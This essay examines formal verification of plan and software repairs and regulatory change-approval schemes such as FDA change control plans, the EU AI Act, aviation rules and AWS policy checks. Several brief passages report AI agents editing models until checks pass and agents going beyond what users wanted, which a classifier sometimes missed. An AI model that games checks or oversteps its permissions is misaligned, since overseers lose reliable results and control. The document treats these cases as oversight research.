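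The most common mistake Newcomb and Ochoa recorded was leaving out part of the requirement. Other formulas lacked a temporal operator or were true in situations the requirement forbids. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) includes a formula that leaves out part of the requirement, though the paper doesn't present this as an error. It translates "Heat water, add tea, serve" as F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve), which a robot could satisfy by serving the tea before heating the water.

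A requirement written in English sometimes has no single correct translation into logic. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times into a logic without temporal operators. The translations differed for 12 of the requirements. In their example, a temperature has to stay between 33 and 40°C, and the translations differed on whether exactly 33 or 40 was allowed.

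### A mistranslation that permits what it should forbid

One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements comes from a system with an automatic mode that an operator can override. The system must permit manual override except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini translated this as:

G((automatic ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override permitted)

The formula looks right because it mentions the exceptions. But when EMCON is active, the left side is false, so the implication is true whatever happens next. Suppose that the controller always permits manual override:

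| Step | EMCON | What the requirement demands next | What the formula demands next | What the controller does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | permit override | permit override | permits override |
| 2 | on | forbid override | nothing | permits override |

A model checker would correctly report that this controller satisfies the formula, although it breaks the requirement at every step after EMCON becomes active. The translation needs a second part:

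G((EMCON ∨ HERO) → X ¬override permitted)

Only about one in six first attempts to write this requirement was correct. An incorrect version could go unnoticed for years if the original controller happened to block manual override during EMCON. A repair that removed the block would pass the same check as the original, as IronFleet's seven-line change did.

Bayat and colleagues' system reduces this risk by using fixed rules to translate each formula back into English for the user to confirm. For the formula above, the user would have to notice that the English contains no prohibition.

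### Rules that nothing triggers

A rule of the form "whenever p happens, q must follow" is true if p never happens. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The hospital's hygiene rule holds vacuously for any plan that doesn't involve entering the isolation room. This is usually harmless.

A repair can accidentally make the rule vacuous. Suppose the hospital converts room 12 into a second isolation room, but nobody adds the label "isolation" to the map. When the old isolation room closes, the planning program replaces it with room 12, and the new plan is "room 12, corridor B, ward". The rule's automaton stays in *clean* throughout, so the plan passes even though a contaminated robot enters the ward.

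A program can also find such cases by checking the plan against G ¬isolation. If the plan passes, the hygiene rule had no effect on it. When the approved plan triggered a rule and the repaired one doesn't, someone should find out whether the robot now avoids the hazard or the model no longer detects it.

One rule in a specification can make another rule's trigger impossible. In the dialysis specification, one rule requires an alarm if the pressure in a vein falls below a limit. Another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Hall and Eiers found that each trigger in the specification was possible on its own, but that the alarm's trigger can't occur if the second rule always holds. An engineer might then delete the alarm as unnecessary, although a real patient's pressure could still fall below the limit.

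Changing a model until a check passes can hide a real error. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write a formal model from a description and revise it until every check gives the result the user expects. This works for a design that engineers can still change. But if the model describes an existing robot, a revision might remove a counterexample by deleting a move that the robot can actually make. A user can guard against this by adding checks that certain states are reachable, such as "the robot can enter the isolation room".

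### Errors that a repair makes more likely

A repair program that keeps editing a plan until it passes may find a gap in the specification by accident. Fonseca and colleagues showed how easily a deliberate search can find one. Their tool disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code until the server no longer ignored duplicate requests but still passed verification. This took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts in three functions they selected.

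Ordinary software tests have the same weakness. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 170 patches that passed their functional tests but had security flaws, although the evidence was weaker for 39 of them. This count doesn't show how common such patches are.

A repair can introduce an action whose description omits an important effect. Suppose the hospital robot gets a new skill for opening the isolation room's back door. The model records that the door is open, but not that opening it lets contaminated air into the corridor. Staff would probably have noticed the omission if the robot had used that door every day.

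A repair can also send the system into a part of the model that nobody has tested, such as the second cleaning station that had run out of disinfectant. Bhargavan describes a similar software bug in a backup routine that never ran on the computers used for testing.

The hardest errors to find concern hazards that the specification doesn't cover. Suppose a detour takes a steel robot past the open door of a room with an MRI scanner, whose magnet can pull the robot in. Nobody wrote a rule about magnets because the approved route was on another floor. Incremental checks, full checks and shields would all allow the detour. To find the hazard, someone has to inspect the new route, or list the dangers in the whole building before any robot plans a route there.

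### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about how far formal guarantees could protect people from advanced AI. David Dalrymple and colleagues argued for relying on them in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for highly capable systems, since tests cover only some of the situations these systems might face. Their approach requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

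In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols and not directly to the physical world. For the most serious threats, such as an engineered disease, a useful proof would need a detailed model of systems as complex as the human body. Supporters of formal verification can answer that a model may be cautious instead of exact. ReachECO, for example, proves a car safe by considering more movements than the car can make. But a cautious model still has to include every relevant kind of effect, and a model that described only walls and corridors would omit an MRI scanner's magnet.

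The work from 2026 weakens the practical objection that proofs take too much expert labour. AI agents wrote the proofs for lean-zip and for all of Philipp's checkers. In Philipp's system, people still decide whether each specification expresses what they want. The system then prevents the agents from changing the specification, but this doesn't make it correct.

The bug studies found that verified components were very reliable, even in protocols that programmers often get wrong, but that assumptions about networks and disks failed repeatedly. Those assumptions are much simpler than a model of how an AI system affects society. Guarantees are therefore most convincing for tasks with a short, clear specification. For example, one of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing a file of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original file, but nobody has a comparably complete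 formula for "the robot harms no patient".

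## Change approval: when a passed check may replace a new decision

Although a check can miss hazards that no rule covers, several industries allow certain changes without a new approval. Usually, someone decides in advance which changes qualify and what evidence each needs. The most detailed rules of this kind cover medical devices that use AI.

### Plans for changing a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell such a device. The company normally has to make a new submission for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that are consistent with a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorized. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't sell a faulty device on the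 promise of repairing it later.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain:

- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes, with the reason for each and how often the company expects to make updates.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the company will collect data, retrain the AI model, test the result and inform users. It sets the pass mark for each test in advance.
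- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, the ways the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making all of them.

A planned change may improve the device's measured performance, let it work with new equipment or inputs, or adapt it to a particular group among the patients it already serves. It must not alter the device's intended use. The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

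| Device | The plan covers | A new submission is necessary for |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | fewer false alarms at about the same sensitivity | predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analysis for doctors | two more smartphones with good enough cameras | heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings | retraining for patients with a particular condition | the same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
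| Feeding-tube check on chest X-rays | higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | detecting a collapsed lung |

Good test results alone don't bring a change within the plan, because the FDA authorized each change only together with a way of testing it. The new alarm was as accurate as the old one, but the plan contained no test for predictions. The ventilator company made a change that the plan covered, but the company couldn't use the agreed method for establishing the right answers.

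If a change fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't make the change. It can't simply lower the pass mark, because changing the plan generally requires a new submission. Departing from the plan generally puts the device in breach of the law, and the FDA can have it seized.

The FDA doesn't review the test results before an update reaches patients. The company keeps them in its quality records, which FDA inspectors can examine. The FDA also expects the company to monitor the device in use, since incident reports alone could miss a slow decline in accuracy. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI, the FDA's adverse-event database can't capture gradual degradation because such degradation isn't a reportable event.

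### An update to a lung-disease test

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under this plan. The research team includes staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

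The first version used only chest scans. The second adds the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air the patient can breathe out). If the lung measurement is missing, the program uses the first version. The plan allowed sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the program detects) and specificity (the share of other patients that it correctly rules out) to drop by at most 10 percentage points each. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

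| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed because both intervals lie well above −10. They also include zero, so the test doesn't establish that version 2 is better.

The two versions disagreed on about ten patients. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that the update corrected eight errors and introduced two new ones. A model checker would reject a repair that introduced even one forbidden execution, but this test compares averages and allows new errors if there are few enough.

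### How far the scheme has spread

The FDA reissued its guidance under the same title in August 2025. The guidance still consists of recommendations, while the 2022 law is binding. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review from November 2026, cites the 2025 edition and warns that an authorized plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of a model.

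The law also allows plans for other devices, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on them as a priority. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the fiscal 2027 priorities include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime and a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Other countries may adopt similar schemes. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that an international forum of regulators finalized principles for them in August 2026.

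Few companies have used the option so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study that found a plan in only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. The researchers concluded that there must be unidentified barriers. With so few plans, there is little experience of what happens after many updates to the same device.

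### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

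*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must describe these changes. A statement such as "We will retrain the model on new scans" might be enough, or the provider might have to state the data, tests and pass marks, as in an FDA plan.

The Act also leaves more of the decision to companies. Many medical devices need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that a government has designated for this. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider does the assessment itself. Nobody outside the company then has to accept the list of future changes beforehand. Authorities can inspect the documentation later, and the provider must keep it for ten years.

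These duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in late 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start to as late as August 2028.

### Changes to aircraft software

Aviation rules divide design changes into minor and major ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. A company can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the FAA the supporting data. The European regulator lets approved design organizations classify changes and approve the minor ones, and audits how they do so.

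An edit's length is a poor guide to its class, since changing one line of code can delay a warning. Engineers therefore carry out a change-impact analysis. They trace the altered requirements and code to everything that depends on them, and check whether the edit affects memory, timing, data flow or the order in which parts of the program run. They then re-verify the affected parts. This is incremental re-verification done largely by engineers instead of an algorithm, and it also fails if the record of dependencies is incomplete.

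DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, also allows "user-modifiable" software. An airline can edit a designated part of the program, such as an electronic checklist, without regulatory review, as long as the edits stay within limits set at the original approval. The manufacturer must protect the rest of the program from anything the airline might put there. As with a shield, one proof about the protected part then covers all later edits.

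Under a supplement called DO-333, a team can use formal methods as verification evidence. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not, and the team has to justify every assumption. A proof can then replace some reviews and tests, but the team must still run tests on the aircraft's actual computer. DO-333 therefore changes how a company shows that its revised software meets the requirements, but not who approves the revision.

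### A formal check on access policies

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, can use a formal check to approve small edits directly. They write access policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny actions such as reading a file. A policy grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. In 2023, AWS introduced CheckNoNewAccess, which compares a revised policy with a reference version and reports whether the revision grants any new access. AWS suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that pass and examine the others more closely.

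Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explained the method behind such comparisons in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). Their tool translates each policy into a formula about a request r, which includes who is asking, what they want to do and which file it concerns. If the policy's "allow" statements are A₁ to Aₙ and its "deny" statements are D₁ to Dₘ, the formula is:

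grants(r) = (A₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Aₙ(r)) ∧ ¬(D₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Dₘ(r))

A solver then looks for a request that satisfies

grants_new(r) ∧ ¬grants_reference(r)

Like a model checker, the solver searches for a counterexample, which here is a request. If none exists, the revision passes, so a pass covers every possible request.

Suppose a hospital's reference policy allows nurses to read all patient records but denies them psychiatric ones.

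| Edit to the reference policy | A newly granted request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only surgical records and keep the denial | none | pass |
| Delete the denial | read a psychiatric record | fail |
| Also allow nurses to change surgical records | change a surgical record | fail |

The second edit only deletes a line, yet it gives nurses more access. A reviewer who assumes a shorter policy is stricter could miss this.

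The solver considers each request separately, so the property can't express a temporal rule such as "nobody may delete a record until a colleague has agreed". The corresponding temporal check would test whether the repaired plan allows any execution that the approved plan ruled out. A repair that only removes moves from a controller would pass, but one that sends a robot through corridor B for the first time would fail. Most of the repairs in robotics would therefore need a new decision from a person.

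### Who sets the boundary

These arrangements differ in who decides what may change and who can look at the evidence afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who sets the boundary | Who can audit the changes | What requires a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | the company proposes it and the FDA authorizes it | FDA inspectors | a significant change outside the plan, or tested in another way |
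| EU AI Act | the provider, with a notified body for many medical devices | national authorities, and the notified body if there is one | an unforeseen change that affects compliance or purpose |
| Minor aircraft change | aviation law, applied by the company | the aviation regulator | an appreciable effect on airworthiness |
| User-modifiable aircraft software | the manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | the aviation regulator | an edit beyond the agreed limits |
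| Access-policy check | the customer's security team, by choosing the reference | the customer's own auditors | any newly granted request |

Only the last arrangement relies on a formal check to decide whether an edit is inside the boundary. In the others, a company employee usually decides, so a company that wants to avoid a new submission has a reason to interpret the boundary broadly.

### What human sign-off catches

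A formal check may miss some harmful changes, but so may the person it replaces. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. They weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But answering many harmless requests can teach people to approve without reading.

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, an AI model that decides which actions to block. It isn't a formal check, and it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The test didn't measure how many of the same actions users would have approved, so it doesn't show whether the classifier is safer than user approval.

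Code review is easier to study because researchers can plant a defect and count how many reviewers find it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review code that failed to check its input properly, a well-known security flaw. Even after a warning that the code contained a vulnerability, 60 of the developers (41%) didn't find it. A formal check for that flaw would catch it every time if someone had written the rule.

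Reviewers also contribute things that such a check would not. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Even a perfect bug detector would therefore not have replaced most of what the reviewers provided.

### Arguments for and against substitution

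The case for letting a check replace approval is strongest when the rule is exact and there are many possibilities to check. A solver can cover every request that an access policy might grant, which a person can't do. Approving safe edits automatically also leaves reviewers more time for the rest. Delay can also do harm, for instance when nurses have to live with false alarms for months while a better version waits for approval.

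Opponents can reply that the approver may know something the rules leave out, such as that the intensive-care unit is full this week. An approval also makes someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk, which a solver can't do. When the FDA authorizes a plan in advance, it accepts the risk of the planned changes, which partly answers the objection about responsibility. But the FDA decides before anyone knows the circumstances in which the company will use the plan, so the objection about missing knowledge remains.

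Another objection is that a company can keep trying updates until one passes. A bad update can pass a formal check only if there is a gap in the rules or the model, but it can pass a statistical test by luck. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The FDA therefore wants companies to keep test data separate from the data they use to develop an update.

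Much of this dispute depends on how often an approver would reject a change that has passed the check, which a hospital could measure. During a trial, the nurse would still decide on every repair, including those that passed, and record the reason for each rejection. If the nurse accepted 100 passing repairs in a row, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate a run of 100 acceptances would occur about 5% of the time. Whether 3% is acceptable depends on what the rejected repairs would have done. The result would also apply only to the kinds of repair that came up during the trial.

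### Small changes that add up

A trial that tests repairs one at a time can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose the hospital has approved the plan "isolation room, corridor B, lift, corridor C, cleaning station, ward". The robot carries a medicine that can be out of the refrigerator for at most 12 minutes. Nobody wrote this limit down as a rule, because the approved trip takes only six minutes. The hospital lets the planning program make a repair without new approval, provided that the new plan obeys the hygiene rule and differs from the current plan in at most one step.

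| Version | Repair | Steps changed from the previous version | Steps changed from the approved plan | Trip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | – | – | – | 6 min |
| 1 | ramp instead of the lift | 1 | 1 | 8 min |
| 2 | courtyard instead of corridor C | 1 | 2 | 10 min |
| 3 | basement passage instead of corridor B | 1 | 3 | 12 min |
| 4 | second cleaning station instead of the first | 1 | 4 | 14 min |

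All four versions obey the hygiene rule, because the robot always visits a cleaning station before the ward. Any one of these repairs, applied by itself to the approved plan, would have made the trip eight minutes long. Together, the repairs spoil the medicine, and the final plan shares only its first and last steps with the one the nurse approved.

Asking the nurse about each repair might not help, because the nurse could easily accept version 4 if the request mentions only a different cleaning station and two extra minutes. The hospital would do better to compare every version with the approved plan. With a limit of two changed steps, the nurse would review version 3 before the robot used it, when the trip still took ten minutes.

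The FDA's guidance includes a similar safeguard. The company should test each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. Suppose a plan allows a loss of up to 10 points in sensitivity, and each update loses 3. With enough test patients, each update would pass the comparison with the previous version. After four updates, the total loss is 12 points, so the fourth would fail the comparison with the original.

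The law also limits when a device with such changes can help another product reach the market. Many devices enter the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. Under the U.S. Code, a company must compare its device with the existing device as it was before any changes under a plan. It can use a changed version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a new submission.

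The access-policy check doesn't need a separate comparison with the original. If version 2 grants nothing beyond version 1, and version 3 grants nothing beyond version 2, then version 3 grants nothing beyond version 1. The limits "differs in at most one step" and "loses at most ten points" can hold between each version and the next but fail between version 1 and version 3.

Even so, two edits that each pass can open access if the check covers only one policy. Suppose the hospital first limits nurses to surgical records and keeps the denial of psychiatric ones. An administrator then deletes the denial, which now seems unnecessary. This edit passes under the formula above because the nurses' policy no longer allows psychiatric records even without the denial. But some nurses also belong to a research group whose policy allows all records. In AWS, a denial in one policy overrides permission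 from another, so only the deleted denial had kept those nurses out of psychiatric records.
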